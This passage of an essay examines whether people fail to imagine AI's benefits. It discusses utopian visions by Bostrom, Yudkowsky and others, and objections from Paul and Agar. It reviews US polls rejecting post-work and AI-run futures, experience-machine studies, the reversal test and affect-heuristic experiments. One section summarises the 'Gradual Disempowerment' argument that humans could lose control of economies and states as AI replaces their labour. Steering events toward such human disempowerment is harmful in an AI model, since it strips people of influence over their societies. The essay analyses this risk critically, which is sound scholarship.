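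The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why Bostrom might write this way. He distinguishes concrete utopias, which describe everyday life in detail, from sublime ones, which emphasise how far the future exceeds our understanding. One of his friends, for example, hopes to spend utopia sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games. Carlsmith worries that concrete visions like this are far too small. He recalls Bostrom's remark that apes deciding whether to evolve into humans might have listed unlimited bananas as an advantage. The apes would have been right, but they would have missed nearly all the other advantages of being human.

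Sublime utopias avoid this mistake but can leave people with nothing to look forward to, because they promise a future that is wonderful in ways people can't comprehend. Carlsmith's solution, which he finds in Bostrom's letter, is to start from the best moments people have had and imagine going much further in the same direction. He thinks this is realistic because small changes in brain chemistry make a large difference to how life feels, and because the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is far from any physical limit.

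The method works best when the imagined life is close to the present one. Someone's happiest afternoon is good evidence that life could contain more such afternoons, but weaker evidence that an experience a thousand times more intense would be better still. Orwell's doubt also applies here, since the afternoon may have been so good partly because it was unusual. Bostrom accepts that humans are "not built for lasting bliss" and proposes to change how they are built. Carlsmith says he could be wrong for a different reason, since human values might turn out to be too small for us to care about anything so far beyond present life.

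Neither Bostrom nor Carlsmith recommends drawing up detailed plans. Bostrom's letter warns that the pursuit of utopia may bring out the worst in people. Carlsmith would leave the design to wiser successors and focus for now on making sure that such successors exist.

### When nobody needs your help

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if all of this succeeded and no practical purpose required human effort, a condition he calls "post-instrumental".

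The problem goes further than losing a job. In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains the book's distinction between shallow redundancy, where machines do all the paid work, and deep redundancy, where they can do almost everything else better too. A retired bus driver facing shallow redundancy could get fit, learn about ships and build model boats. Under deep redundancy, microscopic robots could exercise his muscles while he slept, AI could put knowledge of ships directly into his brain, and a machine could make a better boat in seconds.

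Bostrom thinks a good "leisure culture" would solve the shallow problem by teaching people to enjoy hobbies, conversation, nature and the arts. For the deep one, according to The Independent, he proposes "five rings of defence" against futility. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, arranges Bostrom's suggestions by how much a person demands of life:

| What the person demands | What deep utopia could offer |
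|---|---|
| To feel good | Safe and lasting bliss, produced directly in the brain |
| To enjoy something outside her own head | Art and science, with a greatly improved ability to appreciate them |
| A pleasure that doesn't run out | A cup of tea, which may be as good at 200 as it was at 100 |
| Effort and the chance of failing | Sports, games and mountains |
| To make a difference to somebody | People who arrange to need one another's efforts |
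| To do what no machine can do for her | Religious ritual, or keeping a promise to a dead grandmother |

Mountain climbing already works this way. People could in principle reach the top of Everest by helicopter, but climbers don't feel that this makes the climb pointless. Alexander's example of people needing one another is less convincing. In it, one person arranges to be sad unless another reaches the summit, which he calls a little gimmicky. A handmade present, which The Independent mentions, is a better example, because the recipient values it partly for having been made by a particular person. The retired driver's granddaughter might value his clumsy boat more than a perfect one.

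In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. If scientists could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much he would lift, a contest would hold little interest. If everyone had a robot body, whoever could afford the best one would win. Alexander prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing: zones where utopia is suspended and nobody will rescue a climber who falls. But he also asks what to do when someone lying in a crevasse regrets agreeing to this.

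Alexander also wishes Bostrom had included a story set in deep utopia, but isn't sure he could write one himself. If a sympathetic reader with an unusually strong imagination can't picture such a life just after finishing a book of almost 500 pages on the subject, it is hard to blame the bus driver for not picturing it either.

The philosophical dispute is about what makes a life meaningful. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, which Bostrom discusses, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value, and people in deep utopia would have nothing to add. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating the good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but says Bostrom neither defends it properly against rival theories nor shows how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. Having nothing useful to do might also trouble ambitious professionals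 far more than people who have never based their sense of worth on achievement.

Bostrom also considers a "plastic" utopia, in which people can reshape human nature. They could remove the wish to be useful, along with the distress of being unable to satisfy it. But people who value being useful might regard this as giving up.

### Rules for a life that stays good

*Fun Theory*, a page on the forum LessWrong, describes the study of how to design future societies that people would enjoy living in. Yudkowsky developed the idea partly in reply to critics who say that much longer lives and greater abilities would lead to boredom. His first advice is to imagine an ordinary day after people have got used to utopia, rather than their reaction when they first hear about it. For example, a tired peasant would be delighted to learn that he never had to work again, but might be less happy about it two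 months later.

Several of the rules in *31 Laws of Fun* follow from this:

- Remove drudgery to make room for harder and more interesting challenges, instead of removing effort.
- Keep a supply of new experiences, and let people become more intelligent gradually. Cleverer people get bored sooner but can attempt more.
- Let people do things with their own minds and bodies, or with tools they understand.
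- Give actions lasting consequences, because one excellent video game after another doesn't add up to a life story.
- Keep vastly superior minds out of ordinary people's way.

Some of Yudkowsky's view conflicts with Bostrom's solutions. Yudkowsky holds that an easy way round a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to people who refuse to take it. If so, a climber might lose something just by knowing that a machine could carry them to the top of any mountain. People still climb mountains that helicopters can reach, which counts against this, but few climbers could pay for an easy way round every difficult thing they do. Yudkowsky would restrict what powerful AI does for people, perhaps by giving the world stable rules that are the same for everyone, whereas Bostrom mostly accepts that AI can do everything and looks for activities that remain worthwhile.

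The rules are advice to writers and futurists, based on intuition and ideas about human evolution, and nobody has tested them on a society. Still, they show that a defender of radical change can take the fear of uselessness seriously. Someone who worries that AI would make life too easy has noticed the same problem as Yudkowsky, so their worry may not come from a lack of imagination.

### Choosing what you can't imagine

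The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we can't properly value some experiences until we have them. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned any other way and changes what you care about. One of her examples is having a child. In another, you are offered the chance to become a vampire, and friends who have accepted say that it is marvellous but that no human can understand what it is like.

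The usual way to choose rationally is to work out how good each outcome would be for you, allow for how likely it is, and pick the best option overall. Paul argues that you can't work out how good life as a vampire would be for you. Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't solve this problem, because becoming vampires may have changed their tastes as well as their knowledge.

A new sense or a posthuman mind would be a clear case of this. If Paul is right, part of the failure to imagine AI's benefits is unavoidable, and no film or essay could correct it. Neither sceptics nor enthusiasts can know in advance whether they would love or hate such a life.

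One reply is that people often have good evidence about an experience without knowing what it is like. Someone born deaf can learn that most hearing people value music, few regret being able to hear it, and many go to great trouble to listen to it. But they may also value a deaf way of life that hearing people don't understand. There would at first be nobody to ask about a sense that no one has ever had, so the first volunteers would have to choose for some other reason, such as curiosity. Paul herself suggests that people facing a transformative choice can ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

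Bostrom's letter offers another reply, that the change could be as gradual as a baby's growth into an adult. A person could try a slightly better memory, decide whether she liked it, and then consider the next step. If the steps are reversible, this greatly reduces the risk of choosing blindly. But many small changes, each of which seems fine at the time, could still add up to one that she would have refused at the start.

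### Good for whom?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate improvements to human abilities but objects to radical enhancement, which would raise them far beyond anything possible for people now. He objects even if the resulting lives would be excellent. He thinks that what is valuable for a being depends partly on what kind of being it is, so a posthuman could have a very good life even if becoming posthuman would not be good for a human.

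A person's friendships, projects and tastes suit a mind of roughly human abilities. If her intelligence increased a thousandfold, she might find her husband's conversation as interesting as we find a toddler's, and the novel she had spent ten years writing might seem trivial. She has reason to mind this now, even though she wouldn't mind after the change, when she would have new interests. In Agar's view, her later satisfaction wouldn't show that the change was a success, because the change would have produced the standards by which she judged it.

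Bostrom's second conclusion, that becoming posthuman could be very good for human beings, contradicts this. Growing up is the natural comparison. A six-year-old may see nothing attractive in an adult's evening of wine and conversation, and will lose interest in most of what she loves now, but few people think she would be better off staying six. Somebody who agrees with Agar can reply that children are already becoming adults, that most of them want to grow up, and that their parents and friends will still be able to talk to them afterwards.

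People's present values also leave some room for change. Many adults hope to become wiser or to appreciate things they don't yet understand, so an enhancement that helped them do this would serve values they already have. This weakens Agar's objection to slow changes that a person approves of along the way, but it does little to answer his objection to a sudden, large change. Whole families or communities could also make the slow changes together.

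Agar's objection also doesn't apply to most of Amodei's list. With forty extra years of good health, the bus driver would keep his opinions and have more time with the same wife and friends. It does apply to the new minds and emotions that Bostrom finds most valuable, which are also the benefits that people find hardest to picture.

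## Would people want these futures?

Bostrom and Agar disagree about whether becoming posthuman would be good for the humans who did it. A simpler question is what people say they want. In November 2026 Teslo published results from a Blue Rose Research poll that asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about several futures that AI companies regard as success. Most respondents disliked these futures.

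| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Reject a world without work | 65% |
| Welcome a world without work | 20% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45% |

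Another 15 percent were unsure about a world without work. The idea was slightly less popular than a US takeover of Greenland, which Teslo mentions 23 percent of Americans told Pew they wanted.

More people rejected living under superintelligent AI than said that nobody should build it. At least 14 percent of respondents must therefore have objected to living under it without saying that nobody should build it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a similar attitude to present-day AI. In that survey, 72 percent of US adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024, but people were far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them.

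### How much the wording matters

"A world without work" can mean very different things. The bus driver may think of the year his cousin spent unemployed, because that is the only kind of life without work he has seen up close. Somebody else may think of her mother's retirement. People would probably respond more warmly if they were asked about a world where everyone has a good income and nobody needs a job, although that describes much the same economy.

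The wording of a survey question can change how many people say they are optimistic about AI. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 18 percent of Americans were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, but 44 percent were optimistic about its "future development". The share of pessimists was almost the same, at 39 and 41 percent. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) found a similar pattern across five surveys of attitudes to AI in general. Many people choose a middle answer when one is offered (37 percent did in a recent Pew survey), which shrinks the group with a positive view. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

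Better wording could therefore substantially raise the 20 percent who welcome a world without work, but it would need a much larger effect to overturn a lead of 45 points. The other results may depend more on wording. Someone who wants humans to make "all" major decisions might still let AI make a few of them if given that option. The finding that 58 percent would push a button to stop AI from advancing also fits poorly with the CBS News finding that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. A button makes stopping AI unusually easy, because pushing it takes no effort and works on every country at once.

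People may also answer carelessly about a future they regard as science fiction, though this probably affects their answers less than it would have a few years ago. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 49 percent of US adults expected superhuman AI within five years.

### Who would own the machines

Blue Rose asked more about how a post-work future should be organised in an earlier survey of 12,000 Americans. Ramamurti reports that the most popular answer on ownership was that every citizen should own an equal share of the robots and AI systems. Even more people wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters were somewhat keener on private ownership than Democrats were, but they also preferred broad sharing.

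Respondents were much less enthusiastic about the free time. Young adults and non-voters liked the idea of pursuing their own interests more than other groups did, but even among them fewer than 30 percent thought it was a good thing. Respondents were probably weighing the free time against what they thought people would lose, rather than rejecting the chance to do what interests them, since most agreed that jobs provide dignity and purpose.

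They also preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income. Under a jobs guarantee, the government makes sure that people who lose their jobs get new ones. The firm's March 2026 report found the same preference, by 54 percent to 17. Ramamurti concludes that most people want the dignity of a paid job even if they don't need one to live on.

That may be right, but there are other reasons to prefer a job to a cheque. A government can cut a basic income in the next budget, and people who depend on it have little to bargain with. Some respondents may also not have accepted the premise that machines would do almost everything. If machines did, a jobs guarantee would mean paying people to do work nobody needed, and it isn't clear how much dignity that work would have. A jobs guarantee makes much more sense as a response to losing a job next year.

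The two surveys show that most Americans reject a world without work and that many would want an equal share of the machines if it came. They don't show how many of those who reject it would change their minds if they were guaranteed that share.

### What people would do instead

Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* gives a better idea of how people picture these futures. The firm surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and nearly 1,000 of them answered an open question about how people should earn a living and find purpose as AI takes over more jobs.

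Most respondents named some way forward, usually another job. The most common answers were jobs involving human contact, such as nursing, teaching, therapy and childcare. Republicans most often recommended skilled trades, about twice as often as Democrats did. "AI will never turn a wrench," one wrote. Another asked, "Are we all supposed to be landscapers?" An electrician expected his own job to last another ten to twenty years.

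A smaller group imagined life without having to work and liked it. One man wanted a basic income, which he suggested calling the AI dividend, so that people could pursue "passion projects". Democrats proposed a basic income about seven times as often as Republicans.

Voters who had been told to suppose that AI does more of the work mostly looked for the work it would leave over. This gives the imagination thesis less support than it first seems to, because the question asked how people should earn a living, which assumes that they still have to. Several voters also explained what they valued. A tradesman of forty years had a very clear picture of a good life that included a job, and he described the reward of coming home tired after a productive day and seeing his family succeed.

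In *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a national survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 81 percent of workers said paid work was extremely or very important to their role in their family, 70 percent said the same of their sense of meaning and purpose, and 64 percent of their identity. Money from another source, such as a basic income, could partly replace work as a way to support a family, but it would do less to replace the meaning and identity people get from work.

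In the same survey, most Americans expected fewer and worse jobs rather than the post-work future that enthusiasts describe. Eighty-three percent thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, 68 percent thought most jobs would pay too little for a decent life, and 62 percent thought most of the available jobs would be dull. Only 11 percent of workers were highly confident that government agencies would help if AI seriously affected their jobs. People with these expectations have little reason to associate "a world without work" with leisure and time with family.

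Recent chatbot users were only slightly more hopeful. Thirty percent expected AI to make it easier for workers to flourish five years from now, compared with 26 percent of all adults. Eighty percent of these chatbot users still expected a net loss of jobs.

### Rejecting AI gone right

Teslo thinks the Blue Rose results should worry people who work on AI safety. Much of their effort goes into preventing catastrophe, on the assumption that the world will be good if they succeed. Respondents were judging that world, and most didn't want it. She concludes that if AI companies can't avoid such a future at their present speed, there is a case for pausing until somebody has a better idea.

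But her phrase "AI gone right" is broad, and she limits her claim to "the socio-economic dimension". A person can reject rule by AI and still want AI to cure her mother's Alzheimer's. Some enthusiasts would reject these futures too. Yudkowsky wants vastly superior minds kept out of ordinary people's way, and Amodei is not very confident in an economy run by AI. The poll is strong evidence against one popular vision of success, but there are other visions.

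Teslo also offers an explanation for the numbers. She believes most people sense that these futures would take away the influence they now have through their work and their place in institutions. This is her interpretation, since the percentages don't include reasons, but there is a detailed argument that people would lose this influence.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its own societies without any AI trying to seize it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. A country that needs its people has to keep them fed, educated and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without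 it.

Suppose the bus driver and his colleagues go on strike. The city can't get to work, so the council has to negotiate. Once the buses drive themselves, he still has his vote, but his strike inconveniences nobody. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same to happen across the whole economy, roughly as follows:

1. Companies replace people with AI because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper.
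2. Wages, which have made up around 60 percent of US national income for over a century, shrink towards nothing. Unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, people have less to spend and businesses have less reason to cater to them.
3. Governments come to live off taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on wages, so they have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. Companies spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and culture, which makes the earlier steps harder to undo.

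In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or get richer through shares or a basic income, but a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, and they struggle to afford necessities while the economy booms. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

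The argument relies on a forecast of how institutions would behave in conditions that have never existed. Pensioners do no paid work but have plenty of political influence in most democracies, which suggests that votes can protect people who produce nothing. They are only a partial precedent, though, because their countries still depend on other people's labour. Citizens could also vote now, while governments still need them, to secure the equal ownership that Blue Rose's respondents favoured. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If most people were losing their incomes, unrest might disrupt this process.

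Even so, the argument suggests that someone could picture the free time clearly, believe in the wealth, and still reject the post-work future because she didn't want to depend for the rest of her life on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. In the Elon survey, 52 percent of Americans agreed that AI's effect on the workforce would leave most workers with little control over their futures. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring that worry, although some respondents may just have been thinking about their careers.

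### Longer lives and cleverer minds

Questions about personal change avoid most of these problems, because one person can live to 150 without another losing a job. They also predate the current debate about AI.

In 2013, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. *Living to 120 and Beyond* reports that 56 percent said no, although 68 percent thought most other people would say yes. According to Medical Xpress (2013), 51 percent thought such long lives would be bad for society. Most were giving a first reaction, since Pew found that 54 percent had heard nothing about the idea and only 7 percent had heard a lot.

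More people may want a very long life now than in 2013. Sagon's *Who Wants to Live to 120?* (2013) reported that only 9 percent of respondents wanted to live past 100. Good Faith Media's *Pew Study Examines Thoughts About Aging* (2025) reports that 23 percent did in a newer Pew survey, with 7 percent hoping to live beyond 120. The average age people hoped to reach was 91. If the two questions were similar enough to compare, the share who want to live past 100 has more than doubled in twelve years, which would mean that first reactions can change.

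*How much is enough in a perfect world?* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) is the most thorough study of how much people want. It surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, then 5,650 in 27, and let them choose any amount of several good things. Respondents wrote down how long they would like to live if they aged normally, then how long if a magic pill gave them eternal youth. They could answer "forever". They also chose an IQ, and rated their ideal health, freedom, pleasure, self-esteem and happiness from 0 to 100.

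Most people asked for less than they could have had. The median lifespan they chose was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with eternal youth. In the first study, only 29.3 percent wanted to live for ever, and the average ideal IQ was about 123, which is clever but not rare. On most other scales, people chose 70 to 80 out of 100. More than a third wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose the maximum for happiness, defined as "only happiness, no sadness ever", so Bostrom's lasting bliss apparently wouldn't appeal to most people.

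Hornsey and colleagues read this as evidence that people put sensible limits on good things, and they found that these limits were lower in countries with strong Buddhist, Confucian, Hindu or Taoist traditions. The answers about eternal youth were less modest than that summary suggests, and in some countries they changed a great deal from one study to the next.

| Country | Median lifespan with eternal youth, first study | Second study |
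|---|---|---|
| United States | 150 | 250 |
| Peru | 150 | 500 |
| China | 199.5 | 120 |
| India | 100 | 100 |
| Japan | 100 | 100 |

A median of 250 means that half of the Americans in the second study wanted to live for at least 250 years. We would expect large swings like Peru's if a country is split between people who want to live for roughly a century and people who want to live more or less for ever, because a small change in the size of each group then moves the median a long way.

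How long people want to live depends in large part on whether they would stay young. Americans in the second study chose 95 years with normal ageing and 250 with the pill. This fits the National Geographic survey, in which most people would accept a shorter life to avoid physical and mental decline. Some of the 56 percent who turned down Pew's treatments may have pictured forty years in a nursing home. Slower ageing would shorten or postpone that stage, but someone who has just heard of the idea could easily miss this. The imagination thesis may be right about these people.

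Intelligence is different. The researchers showed respondents a diagram on which 100 was average and 160 was "exceptionally gifted", which probably kept the answers within the human range. But an IQ also describes how a person compares with other people. Someone who chooses 123 may want to keep understanding her friends and being understood by them, which is close to Agar's reason for opposing radical enhancement.

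### Would you leave the machine?

People who turn down a better life might be expressing their values, or they might be attached to whatever they already have. Philosophers have argued about a similar choice since 1974, when Robert Nozick described the experience machine. It would give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank, unable to tell that they aren't real. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, which would mean we care about more than pleasure. He gave three reasons for refusing. We want to write the novel, not just feel as if we had written it. We also care what sort of people we are, and somebody floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

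In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in the machine and could choose to leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54 percent wanted to disconnect, compared with only 13 percent of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison. Of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half wanted to leave.

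If people valued contact with reality above all else, nearly everyone in the first group should have left, and even the prisoners would have had a strong reason to go. De Brigard concluded that people mostly prefer the life they already have, a tendency known as status quo bias. With only about 24 students in each group, the difference between 54 percent and half is too small to be meaningful, but the prisoners' answers clearly differ from the others.

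It may be wrong to call this a bias. A student who stays in the machine keeps the only friends and family she remembers. Turning down a life that looks better in order to stay with them isn't an error of reasoning, and most of us would think worse of her if she left without hesitating.

Igor Douven and Frank Hindriks later tested gentler versions of Nozick's machine. Only 29 percent of their participants would use the original, but 53 percent would take a pill that gave them similar experiences, and 89 percent would take one that improved their abilities. Pills are more familiar than tanks, which may explain the first increase. The second suggests that people are willing to change if the change helps them do things. If so, a new mental capacity could be more popular than a life of leisure, provided that people thought of it as an ability they would use.

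### The reversal test

In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a general way to detect status quo bias. Suppose somebody says that making people more intelligent would be bad overall. Bostrom and Ord would ask her whether making people less intelligent would be good. If she says no, she thinks human intelligence is already at or very near the best level, which would be a remarkable coincidence. She may have a good explanation, but if she can't give one, we have reason to suspect that she prefers the present level because it is the present level.

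Most Americans reject a post-work future, in which nobody has to work. Presumably they would also reject one in which everyone had to work eighty hours a week and nobody could retire. But it would be odd if a working week of about forty hours were ideal, because employers, unions and governments arrived at it through a century of bargaining, and none of them was trying to find the amount of work that makes human life go best.

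But people can reject both extremes without thinking forty hours is ideal. Someone could prefer twenty and still say no to zero, so the Blue Rose question about a world without work can't settle whether people are biased. To detect a bias, a pollster would have to ask about smaller changes, such as a three-day week on the same income. If people rejected that too and couldn't say why, the charge of bias would be much stronger.

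The test is also hard to apply here because it needs a single quantity that can go up or down, like intelligence, and a post-work future changes many things at once, including where people's money comes from, who owns the machines and what happens when workers go on strike. The bus driver might welcome the shorter hours but object to the other changes.

Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version, the double reversal test. In it, a chemical in the water is about to damage everyone's brain, and doctors prevent the harm with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, so people will become cleverer than they ever were. Hardly anyone would want to put some of the chemical back to prevent this, which suggests that an increase in intelligence would not be so bad.

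A similar story could be told about work. For two hundred years, machines have done all the necessary work, and every citizen has owned an equal share of them. People bring up their children, play sport, study and look after one another. A politician would probably lose an election if she proposed to give adults a sense of purpose by requiring them to spend forty hours a week on tasks the machines do better, and taking away their income if they refused.

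That result should trouble people who oppose a post-work future only because they think a life needs a job. It suggests that jobs matter less than having something to do and somebody who values it. But the result has a weakness that the story about the poison lacks, because the citizens who vote against the politician grew up without required work and have tastes and customs that suit that life. People who grew up under almost any arrangement would defend it in the same way, including people who had lived contentedly for two centuries under the rule of a superintelligent AI. A 55-year-old bus driver can't learn from the citizens' votes whether the change would be good for him.

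The story also assumes that everyone still owns an equal share after two hundred years, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Bostrom and Ord accept that the risks and burdens of a change can be good reasons not to make it, and both apply here. A country that tries a three-day week can go back to five days, but if its citizens give up the power to strike and their government stops depending on their taxes, they may be unable to go back even if most of them want to.

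## How do expected benefits affect the risks people see?

People don't usually judge a technology's benefits and risks separately. Those who think it is very useful tend to think it is safe as well, so a change in the benefits they see may also change the risks they see. The imagination thesis seems to assume that someone who rejects a post-work future as too risky has weighed its benefits against a separate estimate of its dangers. If the bus driver has thought of too few benefits, then showing him more should change his mind, even if his view of the dangers stays the same.

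### Rating risks

Engineers often define a risk by how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein instead asked people to rate technologies and activities on numbered scales. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) revisits the psychologists' 1978 study and contrasts it with R. Duncan Luce's work, which focused on outcomes and probabilities.

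Psychologists measure perceived risk by asking people how risky something is, on a scale that might run from "not at all" to "very". They measure perceived benefit with the same kind of question, and call this the psychometric method. The method is quick and works for almost anything, from bicycles to nuclear power. But researchers can't tell from a rating how much harm a person expects, or what kind. Someone who gives nuclear power 7 out of 10 for risk hasn't said how many deaths she expects, or whether she was thinking of a reactor accident or buried waste.

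Risk and benefit are separate in principle. Roller blades offer an enjoyable afternoon and the chance of a collision with a car, and you can't infer much about one from the other. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) give this example in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They argue that risk and benefit probably rise together across real-world activities. A very beneficial activity may be safe or dangerous, but a dangerous activity with little benefit is unlikely to last, because people would ban it.

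People tend to see less benefit in things they consider riskier. They tend to rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found this pattern with two different measures and linked it to people's overall opinion of the activity.

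People may see useful technologies as safer partly because some, such as vaccines, really are both useful and safe. Disagreements about a single technology are better evidence that people don't judge benefits and risks separately. If people who find mobile phones more useful also find them safer, the difference must come mostly from the people, because they are all rating much the same phones.

AI's benefits and risks probably do rise together. Each hope that Cave and Dihal identified depends on much the same technology as the fear they paired with it, so an AI able to deliver the larger benefits could also do more harm. Anyone who thinks of AI as either very beneficial or very dangerous, but not both, may be making the mistake these psychologists describe.

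### The affect heuristic, step by step

Psychologists use the word "affect" for a feeling that something is good or bad. Finucane and colleagues proposed that people often judge both risk and benefit by consulting this feeling, a shortcut they named the affect heuristic. Suppose a pollster asks the bus driver about self-driving buses:

1. The words bring images to mind, such as an empty driver's seat or a news report of a crash, and each image carries a good or bad feeling.
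2. Together these feelings give him an overall impression, which in his case is bad.
3. The pollster asks how risky the buses are. He consults his impression, because that is much easier than estimating accident rates, and answers "very".
4. The pollster asks how beneficial they are. He consults the same impression and answers "not very".

A passenger who associates the buses with unpleasant images would call them risky and of little use, even without comparing the risks with the benefits. A passenger with happier images would call them safe and useful for the same reason.

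Alternatively, the driver might have relied less on feeling and weighed the good points against the bad, then given his overall judgement twice because he took both questions to mean "are these buses a good idea?" Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether feeling or weighing was responsible.

### Judging in a hurry

In one experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, such as cars, chemical plants and cigarettes, on seven-point scales. About half had to give each rating within roughly five seconds, and the rest had no time limit. Weighing pros and cons takes time, so hurrying people should weaken the inverse pattern if weighing produced it, but strengthen it if a quick feeling did.

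Under time pressure, students had a somewhat stronger tendency to rate risks lower when they rated benefits higher. Correlations run from −1, where one rating always falls as the other rises, to +1, where they always rise together. The average correlation between a student's own risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The effect was clearer when Finucane and colleagues compared different students' ratings of the same item. The average correlation was then −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it.

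The experiment was small and the time pressure mild. Unhurried students spent about 5.5 seconds on each rating and hurried students about 4.4 seconds, so neither group thought for long. Still, the weak correlations among the unhurried students suggest that people can judge risk and benefit fairly separately when nobody rushes them. Someone hurrying through a telephone poll about AI may not do so.

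### Information about benefits alone

The other experiment is more relevant to the imagination thesis because it changed what people knew about a technology's benefits. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a paragraph about each, and then rated them again. Depending on their group, they read that the benefits were high, the benefits were low, the risks were high or the risks were low.

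The high-benefit paragraph about nuclear power described an almost unlimited supply of electricity that didn't depend on imported oil. It didn't mention accidents or waste, so it gave students little logical reason to change their minds about the danger. Yet students who read about high benefits tended to lower their ratings of risk. Information about risk also affected perceived benefit. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

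Three technologies and four kinds of paragraph made twelve such comparisons, and ten matched the affect heuristic's predictions. Both exceptions involved paragraphs that described low benefits.

Individual students' responses were much less predictable than the averages. Each paragraph was meant to change one judgement, and it moved that judgement in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other judgement moved as predicted in 45 percent of cases, stayed the same in 31 percent and moved the opposite way in 23 percent. The heuristic therefore describes a tendency in a group, and we couldn't use it to predict with any confidence how the bus driver would react to good news about AI.

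### A larger test

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, using the same paragraphs and the same three technologies.

| What the paragraph described | The other judgement | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Perceived benefit | −1.01 |
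| Low risk | Perceived benefit | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Perceived risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Perceived risk | −0.14 |

The result for high benefit supports the imagination thesis. People who read only about benefits came to see less risk. The change was modest, and the researchers measured it straight after the reading, so we don't know how long it lasted. If the same is true of AI, a fuller picture of its benefits could make people more hopeful and less afraid.

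The result for low benefit fits the thesis less well. The paragraphs describing low benefits persuaded readers that the technologies were less useful, but perceived risk didn't rise. A poor opinion of a technology's benefits therefore isn't always enough to make it seem dangerous. However, the experiment included only people who had just read that there wasn't much benefit, which is different from never having thought of one.

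Information about risk also changed how people saw the benefits more than information about benefits changed how they saw the risks. Convincing people that AI is safer might make it seem more useful too, even if they hear about no new benefits.

Neither experiment shows that feelings caused these changes, because neither team measured how readers felt about the technologies after reading. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". They also mention research in which risk judgements depended more on what people could easily recall than on how they felt. This would matter for AI, since the students in Budapest found bad futures much easier to describe than good ones.

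Even a large and lasting effect would show only that a wider picture of AI's benefits changes minds, not that it gives people a good reason to change them. The readers in these experiments learned almost nothing about danger, yet some still decided there was less of it. If a description of AI curing cancer made the bus driver less afraid that people will lose control of AI, he would be making the same mistake. He could reasonably decide that a cure was worth more risk, but that is different from deciding that the risk is smaller.

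### Seventy-one AI scenarios

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the psychometric method to AI. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from improving our health to destroying humanity, and recruited 1,100 people to represent the population of Germany. Each person rated a random 15 of the statements on five six-point scales. The researchers left one of these, risk to society, out of their analysis because the answers followed those on personal risk too closely. The other four covered:

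- how likely it was to happen
- how risky it would be for them personally
- how useful it would be
- how positive or negative it would be overall, which Brauner and colleagues call its value.

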